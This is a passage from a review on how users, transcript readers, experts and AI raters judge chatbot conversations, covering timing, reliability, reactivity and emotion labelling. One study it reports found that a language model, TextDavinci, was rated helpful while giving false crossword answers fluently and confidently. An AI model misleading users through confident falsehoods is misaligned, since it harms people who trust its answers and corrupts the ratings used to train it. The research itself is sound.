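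Fuglsang and colleagues are more cautious about delay and recommend holding the replay immediately after the session. Their study was a student project at Aalborg University, supervised by two of the researchers on the 2021 paper, and it also used a faulty email program. For example, attaching a file froze the program for two seconds, and the button for adding a contact failed the first three times. They analysed data from 36 participants, of whom 12 watched the replay immediately, 12 after 30 minutes and 12 after an hour. Brain activity and skin conductance during the replay both correlated with the original recordings, but the correlation for brain activity fell significantly as the delay grew. The pictures participants saw while waiting had no detectable effect.

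These conclusions differ less than they seem to, because a signal can match the original less closely after an hour and still match it better than chance after a day. The decline matters more for training labels, since a developer would want to know how much accuracy they would lose by waiting overnight.

Matching signals are also weaker evidence than they appear. Someone who watches a program freeze may become annoyed again without remembering the first annoyance, and her skin would react much the same way. The researchers shifted or stretched the signals in time before comparing them, since people may react sooner or later on a second viewing. This is reasonable, but stretching can make even unrelated signals look more alike. None of these measurements can show whether a person remembers her opinion of an answer, which is what a developer would want from a chatbot user.

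### What a transcript restores

A chat transcript is an obvious memory cue for users who rate a session afterwards, and it records almost all of the assistant's side. It shows the exact wording, the order of events and who wrote what, which people misremember within about a week of working on a text with a chatbot. A tenant rereading her chat, for example, can see that the warning about eviction came several turns after the assistant told her she was within her rights.

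But a transcript contains less of the user's side. Omodei and McLennan, who developed a form of cued recall using head-mounted cameras, noticed that the sounds of footsteps and breathing helped people relive an event. A transcript has no equivalent, and it doesn't show that the tenant was cold, had the tenancy agreement open in another window, or read only the first line of the second reply. It might remind her of some of these things, but only if she still has the memory.

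Rereading may also show her something she missed, such as that the assistant never asked where she lives. Her new rating would then be a better judgement of the reply but a worse record of her original reaction. A researcher can separate the two by asking her both what she thought at the time and what she thinks now, although it is hard to report an earlier opinion accurately once you know why it was mistaken.

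### The cost of asking during the task

Asking people during the session leaves them little to remember, but the question can disturb what it measures. In one small experiment, nine people watched a short film that stopped every three minutes so that they could rate their emotions. After each stop, their skin conductance took about 30 seconds on average to return to normal, which is around a sixth of the time between stops.

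Frequent questions can also change who answers. Dudzik and Broekens note that repeated requests and strict time limits lead to selection bias among participants. If impatient users drop out, the live ratings come from the more patient ones, and any difference from everyone's later ratings could reflect who rated as well as when they rated.

The larger problem for chatbots is reactivity, where asking for a judgement changes the judgement or the behaviour that follows. If an app asks the tenant after every reply whether the answer was accurate, she may start to check the answers, notice that the law differs from place to place, and ask about it. The chatbot then responds to her question, so the request for a rating has changed the rest of the conversation, whereas a film plays the same way whatever the viewer thinks of it.

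Comparing a user's live ratings with her later ones can't show how the live questions changed the conversation, because both are ratings of the changed conversation. Researchers need a second group who give no live ratings, like the one in Kahneman and colleagues' repeat of the cold-water experiment.

### Explaining a judgement afterwards

Researchers who want to know why someone made a judgement must also choose between interrupting the person and waiting until the task is over. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) chose to wait, citing the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, on the grounds that a report given after the task can't affect a judgement already made. The person must then reconstruct her reasons from memory, which He, Qi and colleagues made easier with a form of cued recall.

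Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of assistant replies from a public Anthropic dataset. They chose reply A, reply B or "neutral" while software recorded how they moved through the page. They then watched a replay of their actions and explained their reasoning aloud. They made 4,200 judgements, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness.

The researchers wanted a language model to predict how a particular annotator would judge new pairs. They showed the model between one and eight of that person's earlier judgements, sometimes with the spoken reasons, the record of mouse and page activity, or both. They tested the predictions on 60 other judgements by the same person. In the best case, the model was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than one given no information about the annotator. The spoken reasons helped most, while the activity record often made predictions worse.

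This is useful evidence that explanations given afterwards contain information about how a person judges, but it doesn't prove that they describe what she was thinking at the time. An annotator might choose a reply on impulse and later say that she prefers short answers. If she usually does prefer them, her explanation will still help predict her next choice. Because the annotators gave each judgement only once, the experiment can't show whether they would have chosen the same reply after explaining themselves.

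### Giving the same rater the same item again

Before attributing a changed rating to memory, researchers need to know how much ratings change anyway. They measure this by having annotators label the same items twice, and call the result intra-annotator or test-retest agreement. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) studied how time affects this agreement in hate speech labelling. Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) later proposed using it to separate sources of variation in labels. If two annotators disagree with each other but each gives the same labels twice, they probably have different standards. If neither is consistent, the items may be ambiguous or the annotators careless.

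*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) cites the 2025 paper and goes further by treating changes in one annotator's labels as a kind of training data.

People can agree almost perfectly with their own earlier labels when the task has clear rules. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes an expert in medieval Latin who marked the grammar of recurring legal-style formulas on occasions weeks or months apart, without a record of the earlier decisions. The expert assigned the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and linked words the same way every time. The paper calls these figures an upper bound because repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently. Rating a chatbot's advice has no comparable rulebook, so a developer should expect less consistency.

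A changed label can also be an improvement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studied how annotators' competence developed by comparing the techniques of social influence they identified in the same texts before and after a long period of annotation work. An annotator who has learned to recognise a technique will contradict some of her old labels, which lowers her test-retest agreement even though her labels have improved.

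Test-retest figures also help to interpret a gap between live and later ratings. If two sets of ratings are both noisy, they can't correlate perfectly even when the underlying opinion is identical. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of live ratings × reliability of later ratings)

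Suppose users' live and later ratings correlate at 0.60, and each has a reliability of 0.70. The correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86, so much of the apparent change was noise. If both reliabilities were 0.90, the corrected correlation would be 0.67, and much more of the apparent change could be a real change of opinion.

The reliabilities are hard to measure because people who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes a rating look more reliable than it is. With transcript readers, a researcher can wait until they have forgotten their answers, since they will reread the whole transcript before rating it again. But by the time a user rating from memory has forgotten her score, she has probably forgotten much of the conversation too.

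### Users of AI assistants

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, collected interview answers and ratings from the same users just after a chat. Between December 2024 and January 2025, paid online workers chatted for about ten minutes with one of six assistants, without being told which. CLUE, the researchers' language-model interviewer, then asked the workers whether the assistant had understood them, met their needs and seemed credible. It followed up on some of the answers and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, and it could refer to the chat throughout. After removing poor-quality data, the researchers kept 1,206 sessions.

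The users gave an average rating of 4.58 out of 5, but their comments were much less enthusiastic. Another language model scored the comments about their general opinion from 1 (bad) to 3 (good), and the average was 1.97, almost exactly the midpoint.

| Assistant | General opinion in comments (1–3) | User's own rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.10 | 4.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.06 | 4.38 |
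| GPT-4o | 2.05 | 4.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.02 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.80 | 4.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.68 | 4.58 |

The two measures, which come from the same interviews, also rank the assistants differently. Llama received the highest ratings but the second-lowest comment score, while DeepSeek-R1 received the lowest ratings but the second-highest comment score. On both measures, the difference between these two assistants is several times its standard error.

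Some of this discrepancy may come from the method. The interviewer asked what the assistant could do better, which invites criticism, and the automatic scores for general opinion were imperfect, correlating at 0.77 with human scoring of the same comments. Even so, the same person gave the comments and the rating within minutes, too soon to forget much, so the form of the question can produce a large discrepancy by itself.

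CLUE did not collect ratings during the chat, and its assistants are no longer current because the study ended in January 2025. None of these studies had users of a current AI assistant rate each reply as it came and again later. Such an experiment would need to use the same question and scale both times. To detect reactivity, it would also need a group who rated only afterwards. At the later rating, half of each group could work from memory and half from the transcript. If the tenant's ratings fell only when she reread the chat, the cause would more likely be something she noticed in the text than the passage of time.

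## Users' ratings against transcript readers' ratings

Developers often pay people who took no part in a conversation to read and score it. Unlike a user who rates their own session a second time, these readers may not share the user's aims. Several research teams have collected scores from both users and outsiders for the same conversations or outputs, and these scores show how well outsiders' ratings can substitute for users' ratings.

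Users in these studies rated their conversations afterwards, so both they and the transcript readers gave retrospective ratings. Users knew what they had wanted from the conversation, while readers had to infer it from the text. Delay matters less here than in the memory experiments because a reader who has just finished a transcript has had little time to forget it.

### Four chatbots and 1,920 dialogues

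Svikhnushina and Pu took their 1,920 dialogues from an earlier experiment in which participants received an emotion and a situation, then talked to a chatbot as if the situation were real. Half the situations were pleasant and half unpleasant. Afterwards, participants rated the dialogue overall, as well as how polite, empathetic, likable and repetitive the chatbot was and whether it made sense. In October 2023, three crowd workers read each dialogue and answered the same questions.

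The readers hardly agreed with one another (alpha 0.05 to 0.11), even after the researchers had rejected a quarter of the submitted work. Users rated the four chatbots differently, rated pleasant and unpleasant situations differently, and their preferences among the chatbots varied with the kind of situation. The readers' ratings showed only the first of these three effects, and that difference was mainly between one chatbot and the rest.

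For single dialogues, the readers' and users' ratings correlated at 0.32, so one accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the other. When Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the ratings for each system, the correlation rose to 0.97.

The 0.97 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how close the averages lie to a straight line. The Spearman correlation, which compares only their order, was 0.61, and chance could explain it (p = 0.11). That p-value is consistent with a comparison of eight averages, probably two for each of the four chatbots, one in pleasant situations and one in unpleasant ones. If both groups rate one chatbot far above or below the others, the Pearson correlation can be close to 1 even when they disagree about the order of the rest. So the readers could tell very different chatbots apart, but there is only weak evidence that they ranked similar ones correctly.

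### Why averages can be right when single labels are wrong

A reader's score for one conversation reflects the chatbot's usual quality, whatever was particular to that conversation, and the reader's error. Averaging over hundreds of conversations keeps the chatbot's usual quality and cancels out most of the rest.

Suppose readers score chatbot X half a point higher than chatbot Y on average, and their scores for each chatbot's conversations have a standard deviation of 1. If a reader scores one conversation from each, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, so the reader will score X's conversation higher only 64% of the time. With 480 conversations from each chatbot, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is 1.41 / √480 = 0.06. The half-point gap is nearly eight times as large, so the averages will almost never come out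 in the wrong order.

Training labels are harder to get right, because the reader has to judge which of two particular responses or conversations was better. Both often come from the same assistant, so the reader can't rely on differences in quality between chatbots. If Svikhnushina and Pu calculated the correlation of 0.32 across all four chatbots together, those differences account for some of it, and the correlation among one chatbot's conversations could be even lower.

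Training a reward model on thousands of labels averages out some of the readers' random errors, but it doesn't help if readers consistently overlook something that matters to users.

Svikhnushina and Pu also gave the transcripts to GPT-4, with detailed instructions from their earlier work, and its ratings of single dialogues correlated with the users' at 0.58. GPT-4 hadn't taken part in the conversations either, so the text contained more information about users' opinions than the crowd workers had extracted from it. The workers' low correlation with users therefore doesn't prove that they missed something only a participant could know. Their inconsistency would have limited the correlation in any case. With an alpha of 0.11 for one worker, the average of three has a reliability of roughly 0.27, which caps its expected correlation with anything else at about 0.52.

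### Readers who agree with each other but not with the user

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, came closer to changing only the person giving the rating. They recruited 51 users at a university, who asked their own questions over 45 days in late 2021 and early 2022. One of 25 people played the assistant in each dialogue, searching the web and writing the replies, because the researchers considered the search systems of the time too poor. The study produced 1,131 usable dialogues in Chinese.

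After each dialogue, the user rated each reply and then the whole dialogue, on a scale from 0 to 4. Readers, working in groups of three, later rated the dialogues using the same scale and order. They read the entire dialogue first and were told to put themselves in the user's position.

When all three readers gave a dialogue the same grade, the user had also given that grade 62% of the time. When only two readers agreed, the user matched them 48% of the time. Many of the mismatches were between the top two grades, "satisfied" and "highly satisfied". Merging those grades raised the match rate to 91% when all three readers agreed and to 68% when only two did.

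The 91% agreement may be partly due to chance, since people who are satisfied with most dialogues will often give the same rating. Even when the researchers reduced the scale to satisfied or not satisfied, the user agreed with the minority reader in 36% of the dialogues on which readers split two to one. A developer who labelled those split dialogues by majority vote would get the user's view wrong in that 36%.

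Chu and colleagues then asked readers who disagreed to reconsider. The readers first learned only that they had disagreed, then saw one another's original grades, and finally met to discuss the dialogue.

| Stage | Agreement among readers (Fleiss' kappa) | Agreement with user, five grades | Agreement with user, top two merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | −0.13 | 33% | 62% |
| After learning that they disagreed | 0.18 | 31% | 62% |
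| After seeing the other grades | 0.40 | 36% | 64% |
| After discussion | 0.96 | 35% | 63% |

Discussion brought the readers into almost perfect agreement with one another, with a kappa of 0.96, but hardly any closer to the user. Their agreed grade still differed from the user's in about two dialogues out of three. Reliability had improved without validity, and a developer who saw only the kappa could not have known this. A senior annotator who read the three readers' reasons and chose a grade matched the user's grade slightly more often than the discussion did, in 38% of dialogues, and cost less.

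These figures look worse than the 48% and 62% above, probably because they cover only dialogues on which the readers initially disagreed. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of 159 dialogues, and leaving out the unanimous cases would also explain a kappa below zero.

Users and readers may also differ only in how severely they grade, which largely cancels out in a preference pair. Chu and colleagues therefore compared pairs of dialogues that the same user had graded differently. The readers' first ratings ranked the two dialogues in the same order as the user in 71% to 77% of pairs, depending on how the researchers combined the three readers' ratings, or 75% to 79% after merging the top two grades. Discussion didn't improve these results.

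A second test used only pairs in which the user was satisfied with one dialogue and not the other, and limited how often any dialogue could appear. The readers' overall ratings identified the satisfying dialogue 65% of the time, and 69% after discussion, compared with 50% for guessing. Preference labels based on these ratings would be wrong about users' satisfaction about a third of the time.

Chu and colleagues also looked for the causes of large gaps by examining 33 dialogues on which the user and readers differed by at least two grades. They drew on users' suggestions for improvement, as well as notes and recordings from the readers' discussions. The user gave the lower grade in 29 of the 33 dialogues.

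| Why the user gave the lower grade | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| Reply too short to be useful | 8 |
| Reply too long | 3 |
| Reply didn't answer the question | 2 |
| Reply one-sided or subjective | 2 |
| Reply too slow | 2 |
| Aggressive tone, outdated information, poor organisation, or no clarifying question (one each) | 4 |
| User gave no reason | 8 |

Only the slowness of the replies would clearly have been missing from a plain transcript. Readers could see how long a reply was, but they didn't know how much detail the user needed or how much she was willing to read. In one of the four dialogues that the readers graded lower, the user made the same criticisms as the readers but still gave a high grade.

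In this study the readers were usually more lenient than the users, unlike the reader of the tenant's chat. An assistant trained on these readers' labels might have learned that very short answers were acceptable. But the study had only 33 dialogues, and people rather than an AI wrote the replies. Today's assistants may annoy users in other ways, so the result is better evidence that readers and users judge the same text differently than that readers are still the more lenient group.

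### From turn scores to a conversation score

If readers could judge single turns well, a developer might combine their turn scores into a score for the whole dialogue. Chu and colleagues found that users and readers agreed somewhat more on single turns than on whole dialogues. On the harder cases, users and readers agreed on about 39% of turns and 33% of dialogues when using all five grades.

*User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of rating on 687 conversations between real users and a spoken chatbot. The conversations averaged about 12 turns, and each user gave a rating at the end. A staff annotator later marked every reply as 1 (no problem) or 0 (a problem) and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The paper reports that a conversation's average mark for its replies correlated reasonably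 well with the annotator's overall rating but not with the user's, though it gives no figures for this.

Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that users, who heard the conversation only once, had forgotten parts of it, while annotators could reread it, but they didn't test this explanation. The turn marks may also have agreed with the annotator's overall rating because the same person gave both. An annotator who thinks abrupt changes of subject are a serious fault will mark down both the replies and the conversation, while a user who enjoys them won't. In addition, a dull reply and a delightful one can both be marked "no problem".

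In Chu and colleagues' data, the average of the users' own turn ratings correctly predicted which dialogue satisfied the user in 87% of pairs, while the average of the readers' turn ratings did so in 67%. The dialogues and the users' verdicts were the same in both comparisons, so forgetting isn't needed to explain why readers' turn scores predict users' verdicts poorly. The 87% is probably inflated, because the users rated every turn just before giving their overall rating and may have based one on the other.

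A plain average treats every turn as equally important. More generally, if s₁ to sₙ are the turn scores, the conversation score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where the weights w add up to 1. Ghazarian and colleagues found that later turns had more effect on overall scores, without specifying whether this held for users, annotators or both. Chu and colleagues predicted users' satisfaction better when they gave early turns more weight.

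The choice of turn weights can reverse a preference label. Suppose one conversation has turn scores of 4, 3 and 1 and another has 1, 3 and 4. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first scores 3.1 and the second 2.2. If the developer reverses the weights so that the last turn counts most, the scores swap and the second conversation is preferred.

Both findings may be right for their own kind of conversation. Chu's dialogues contained only about three replies, and the first probably dealt with the question that brought the user there. A spoken chat of 12 turns often has no main question, and a user who gets bored may leave, so the last turns are more likely to contain the reason for a low rating. Memory could also contribute to the difference, because the spoken chatbot's users couldn't look back at what it had said, while Chu's users reviewed their dialogues when rating them.

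Giving early turns extra weight in simple averages improved Chu's predictions by less than two percentage points, whereas replacing readers' turn ratings with the user's improved them by 20. Adding data on user behaviour also helped a little. A model that combined readers' turn ratings with patterns in when users continued or ended a dialogue picked the satisfying dialogue in 70% of pairs. A developer whose only ratings come from readers may therefore improve predictions more by adding data on what users did than by refining how turns are weighted.

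### Experts and automatic raters

In *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison using modern language models and professional readers. They built five health-coaching chatbots on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is no longer current. Some gave advice straight away, some mostly asked questions, and others mixed the two. Thirty-one people each talked to all five about a concern they chose from a list, such as sleep or exercise, producing 155 transcripts.

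After each conversation, the user answered 19 questions from four questionnaires. Three coaching experts later answered the same questions from the transcripts, and the researchers averaged their scores. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also answered them from the transcripts. The table gives the intraclass correlation for each pair. The researchers count values above 0.4 as fair agreement.

| Subject of the questions | Experts and users | Automatic rater and users | Experts and automatic rater |
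|---|---|---|---|
| How usable the chatbot was | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| The working relationship with the coach | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| How well the coach motivated the user | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| How well the coach helped to set goals | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The experts matched users moderately well on every subject except motivation. A reader can see that a coach asked about a user's reasons for exercising, but can less easily tell whether the question made the user want to exercise. The experts agreed with users slightly more about usability than about goals, so Srinivas and colleagues' observation that agreement was highest for more objective questions, such as those about goals, is true of the automatic rater but not of the experts.

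The chatbots differed a lot in quality, which makes it easier for experts and users to agree. One chatbot was so weak that only 3% of users ranked it first or second overall. An expert who recognised that chatbot and scored all its conversations low would have agreed with many users, even without judging individual conversations well. One expert's scores would also probably match users' ratings less closely than the average of three experts' scores.

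The automatic rater matched users' ratings less closely than human readers did here, but more closely in Svikhnushina and Pu's study. The two teams used different models, instructions and measures of agreement, but the choice of human readers may explain much of the reversal. The readers here were coaching professionals, who are harder for an AI rater to outperform than the other study's crowd workers, who barely agreed with one another. Neither study supports a general rule that AI raters match users' ratings more closely than human readers do.

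More recent studies suggest that readers still find it hard to judge a conversation from the user's side. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators chose which of two dialogues the user would find more satisfying, or called them a tie. Two annotators agreed 47% of the time, or 65% when neither called a tie. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that two people who judged whether chatbots had completed real users' tasks agreed on 62% of labels. They differed mainly over chats with no concrete task, such as one where the user only said hello. These figures measure how often readers agree with each other, not with users, but when two readers disagree about whether a user was satisfied, at least one of them is wrong.

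### When users and outsiders favour different systems

Users and outsiders can value different things, and averaging over many conversations doesn't remove that difference. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, found examples of such differences with four early language models. Their framework, HALIE, measures both the process of working with a model and the final output, from the user's and an outsider's points of view.

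In one task, 39 crowd workers edited news summaries written by the models. They found TextDavinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, the most helpful (4.2 out of 5), and its summaries needed the fewest changes. They rated TextBabbage, a smaller model trained in a similar way, 3.4 and changed its summaries the most. But outside raters who judged the unedited summaries considered 89% of TextBabbage's consistent with the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's, and rated TextBabbage's slightly more relevant.

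TextBabbage had copied much longer passages from the articles. Copying keeps a summary faithful to its source, but it may leave the user with more rewriting to do. The outsiders saw only the output and answered a different question (whether the summary was consistent and relevant, not whether it was helpful), so they weren't necessarily wrong. Because the raters, the question and the material they saw all differed, the study can't show which of them caused the reversal. A developer who relied on the outsiders' scores would have selected a model that users found less helpful.

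The pattern was similar when people wrote metaphors with the models' help. Users found TextDavinci the most helpful, while outsiders gave the highest marks to sentences written with the original Davinci model. But the study was small, and chance could explain these differences.

### Whether the user's rating is the correct one

Calling a reader's label wrong because it differs from the user's assumes that the user is right. Svikhnushina and Pu make this assumption when they recommend that developers prioritize first-party ratings. It is reasonable if the label is meant to measure satisfaction, because the user knows best whether she was satisfied. Her rating can still be noisy, since she may answer carelessly or use the scale unusually.

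Even this authority is weaker when the user is acting out an assigned situation. Svikhnushina and Pu's participants could report what they thought of the chatbot, but could only imagine how satisfied someone really in that situation would have been. Chu's users had a better basis for judging because they asked their own questions.

Users' ratings don't establish whether a model's answers are accurate. Lee and colleagues asked 350 crowd workers to solve crosswords, each with help from one of several language models. Users rated TextDavinci 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, significantly higher than the other models, none of which scored above 2.3. But it led to significantly more correct letters in only one of the five puzzles. In another, people who used it did significantly worse, although they still found it more helpful. Lee and colleagues suspect that people found the model helpful because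 it gave false answers fluently and confidently.

People solving a crossword can notice mistakes because each answer has to fit the squares and the letters already there. The tenant has no similar way to check what the assistant told her about rent.

Taking part in a conversation also gives people limited authority to judge harm. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowd workers to try to make Anthropic's models say harmful things. After each conversation, the worker rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers later read 1,000 of the transcripts and rated them on the same scale.

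Fleiss' kappa for the four raters (the original worker and three reviewers) was 0.32 on the full scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to successful or not. For the reviewers alone, kappa on the two-grade scale was 0.55. If the four-rater figure is roughly the average over all six pairs of raters, kappa between the worker and a reviewer was about 0.43. So the worker's judgement differed somewhat from the reviewers', but the reviewers also disagreed a good deal with one another about what counted as a success.

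It isn't obvious whose judgement should count in these cases. The worker knew what she had been trying to obtain, but she also had a personal interest in having succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues also point out that they didn't know whether workers who asked for instructions to make bombs or drugs had the expertise to evaluate the answers. A worker or reviewer who knew little chemistry could mistake a convincing but useless recipe for a success.

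Replacing users with experts doesn't guarantee a consistent standard for every question. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a paper on emotional support from AI systems, reports that two experts agreed closely on how well the systems soothed people (kappa 0.80) but much less on a quality called "Endorse" (0.40).

A developer needs to decide what a label should measure before choosing who should give it. The tenant's four stars are good evidence that she found the conversation helpful, but the reader's 2 out of 7 is better evidence that the assistant failed to ask where she lived. Neither rating shows whether she can lawfully withhold her rent, which someone who knows the local housing law would have to judge. If the developer averaged these judgements into a single score, a pleasant wrong answer and a curt correct one could receive the same label.

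## Feelings and expectations that a transcript does not show

Suppose the tenant ends her chat with "ok, thanks". She may be relieved, or she may have given up and is just being polite. If 60 of every 100 users who end similar chats this way are satisfied and 40 have given up, a reader's best option is to answer "satisfied" every time, which is wrong for 40 of them. Adding readers wouldn't reduce this error, because careful readers would all give the same answer.

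Readers can also do worse than this limit if they overlook clues in the text, as Svikhnushina and Pu's crowd workers probably did. Most research on this question concerns emotions rather than opinions of an assistant's replies, but a user's satisfaction depends partly on feelings that are just as hard to see.

### Emotions in written messages

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users in the United States to submit their own posts, 729 in total. The writers selected every emotion they thought each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these. Five language models, all from 2024 or earlier, also labelled the posts.

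Kappa between the writers' labels and the outsiders' majority view ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The table shows two other measures, averaged over the emotions, and the F1 score, which combines them and is 1 for a perfect match.

| Who labelled the posts | Share of their labels that the writer also chose | Share of the writer's labels that they found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers with the writer's background | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
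| Other readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Readers who shared the writer's background did better, by a statistically significant margin, but still missed about seven in ten of the writer's labels. The language models found half of the labels with no loss of precision, so the posts contained clues that the readers hadn't used. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race improved their labels only slightly.

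Outsiders did well when a post named the feeling or included a phrase such as "thank you". They did badly with posts such as one that only introduced a pet dove, but that the owner had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Many of the misread posts came from Reddit discussions, and the outsiders hadn't seen the rest. In other cases, the writer chose "neutral" for a post that sounded emotional.

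The writers' own labels are also imperfect. Some of the posts were up to a year old, so the writers may have been reconstructing what they had meant. They were also asked what the post expressed rather than what they had felt. Li and colleagues suspected that some of these labels were careless but kept them because nobody else could check them.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) used conversations closer to those with an assistant. In the study, 179 Dutch speakers each acted out 12 customer-service problems, such as trouble with a flight or an online order, with what they were told was a chatbot. A student was actually typing the replies and steering each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad ending. After all 12 conversations, which took about an hour and a half, participants went back to the first one and labelled the emotions in their own messages.

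Three outsiders who labelled a sample of the conversations agreed moderately well with one another (alpha 0.61). Their average agreement with the participants was only 0.21.

The outsiders' labels for gratitude were highly reliable but often differed from the participants'. Kappa among the outsiders was 0.96, probably because they all relied on words like "thanks". Of the messages that either a participant or an outsider labelled as grateful, both applied the label to only 28%, and the outsider alone applied it to 56%, presumably because many participants were just being polite.

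Outsiders also usually missed relief, fear and admiration when participants reported them, and they often read relief as gratitude. They read some neutral requests as desire and some annoyance as neutral. Missing annoyance is probably the most worrying of these errors for a developer, because it makes a dissatisfied customer look like an ordinary one.

Some of the disagreement may be about what the labels mean. The outsiders included two trained annotators who had earlier played the chatbot, while the participants had no training and may have understood "desire" differently. The participants were also acting, and 47 of them strongly suspected or knew that a person was writing the replies.

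### Emotions in recordings

Recordings contain tone of voice and sometimes facial expressions, which a transcript leaves out. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested whether models trained on observers' labels could predict how speakers rated their own feelings. The researchers trained audio and text models on observers' ratings of podcast clips, then tested them on other recordings. The ratings covered how negative or positive a feeling is (valence) and how calm or excited the person is (activation). The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls if one set is consistently higher than the other.

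For 273 unscripted monologues, agreement between the models' predictions and the speakers' own ratings was about 0 for activation (how excited they felt) and about 0.3 for valence. The audio model's agreement with observers' activation ratings of the same recordings was 0.48, so it had learned to recognise who sounded excited, though this hardly helped it predict who reported feeling that way.

The results were better for a second set of recordings, in which actors performed conversations. The audio model scored 0.53 for activation and 0.42 for valence against the actors' own ratings. The actors watched their recordings before rating themselves, while the people in the monologues rated themselves straight after speaking. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is probably why self-ratings and observers' ratings agreed more closely for the actors. The actors' clips were also much shorter, and actors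 may show emotions more clearly than other people do.

If the explanation is right, it complicates cued recall. A tenant who rereads her chat before rating it may agree more with a transcript reader because she is now judging from the same text. Their agreement wouldn't prove that either rating reflected what she felt during the conversation.

El-Tawil and colleagues also had a language model score how personally significant each recording was to the speaker, from 1 to 5. The match for valence was near zero for the least significant monologues and rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for highly significant ones. People may express themselves more openly about things that matter to them. If so, a reader could judge the feelings of a tenant afraid of eviction better than those of someone casually asking for a recipe.

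But significant stories may also include more very happy and very sad ones, which are easier to tell apart. The researchers found almost no correlation between significance and valence. This doesn't rule out that explanation, because the correlation would also be close to zero if happy and sad stories both scored high on significance.

*Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators* (Komatani, Takeda and Okada, 2023) came closest to varying only who gave the rating. Participants in Japan chatted for 15 to 20 minutes with an animated character controlled by a hidden operator. Immediately afterwards, 60 of them watched the video of their conversation and rated how much they had enjoyed each exchange, from 1 to 7. Five outsiders watched the same videos and rated the participants' enjoyment on the same scale.

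The correlation between a participant's ratings and the outsiders' average ratings was 0.43 on average, ranging from 0.01 to 0.79 across participants. Everyone had seen the same faces and heard the same words, so the outsiders lacked only the participant's memory and inner state. The outsiders agreed with one another more about participants who described themselves as agreeable. Komatani and colleagues suggest that such people may express their feelings visibly.

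In a larger group of 155 dialogues, participants and outsiders also answered 18 questions about the whole conversation. Their average answers correlated at 0.34. They agreed most on whether the dialogue had been unsatisfying (0.38) and hardly at all on whether it had been cooperative (0.07). A single scale from positive to negative accounted for 79% of the variation in the outsiders' answers and 48% in the participants'. This looks like a halo effect, in which one overall impression shapes all the answers. However, the researchers averaged the answers of five outsiders, and averaging makes answers look simpler by removing individual quirks, so the true difference is probably smaller.

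Some researchers ask outsiders to imagine themselves in the user's place. Chu and colleagues did this with their readers, and *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) did the same when comparing users' and outsiders' views of how similar a chatbot's style was to the user's. The instruction clarifies what the outsider should estimate but doesn't supply any of the missing information.

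### Ratings that depend on the user's choice of partner

These studies suggest that developers should ask users directly. But a user's rating also reflects things the assistant didn't cause, such as her mood, her opinion of AI and what she has heard about the product.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned partners at random, so many people didn't get the one they had chosen. Participants knew whether their partner was an AI or a human. They chatted for five minutes and then rated the conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the combined analysis covered 944 people.

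Among the 529 people who talked to the AI, those who had chosen it reported more empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction than those who had wanted a human. The researchers had a language model score the empathy in the AI's replies and found practically no difference between the two groups (p = 0.98). Only people who had chosen the AI gave it higher empathy ratings than the human partners received.

Shi and colleagues conclude that giving people the partner they had chosen changed their experience of the conversation but not the AI's behaviour. The first part is less certain because the researchers randomised the partner but not the choice, so people who chose the AI may have liked AI more from the beginning. The results for human partners support this alternative, because among people who talked to a human, those who had asked for one didn't rate the conversation any higher than those who had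 wanted the AI. The AI's replies may also have differed in ways the empathy scores didn't measure, such as the quality of their advice.

In either case, a developer comparing the two groups' ratings could wrongly conclude that the AI gave one group better replies. A reader who scored only the empathy in the transcripts would avoid that mistake but would miss that one group felt less supported.

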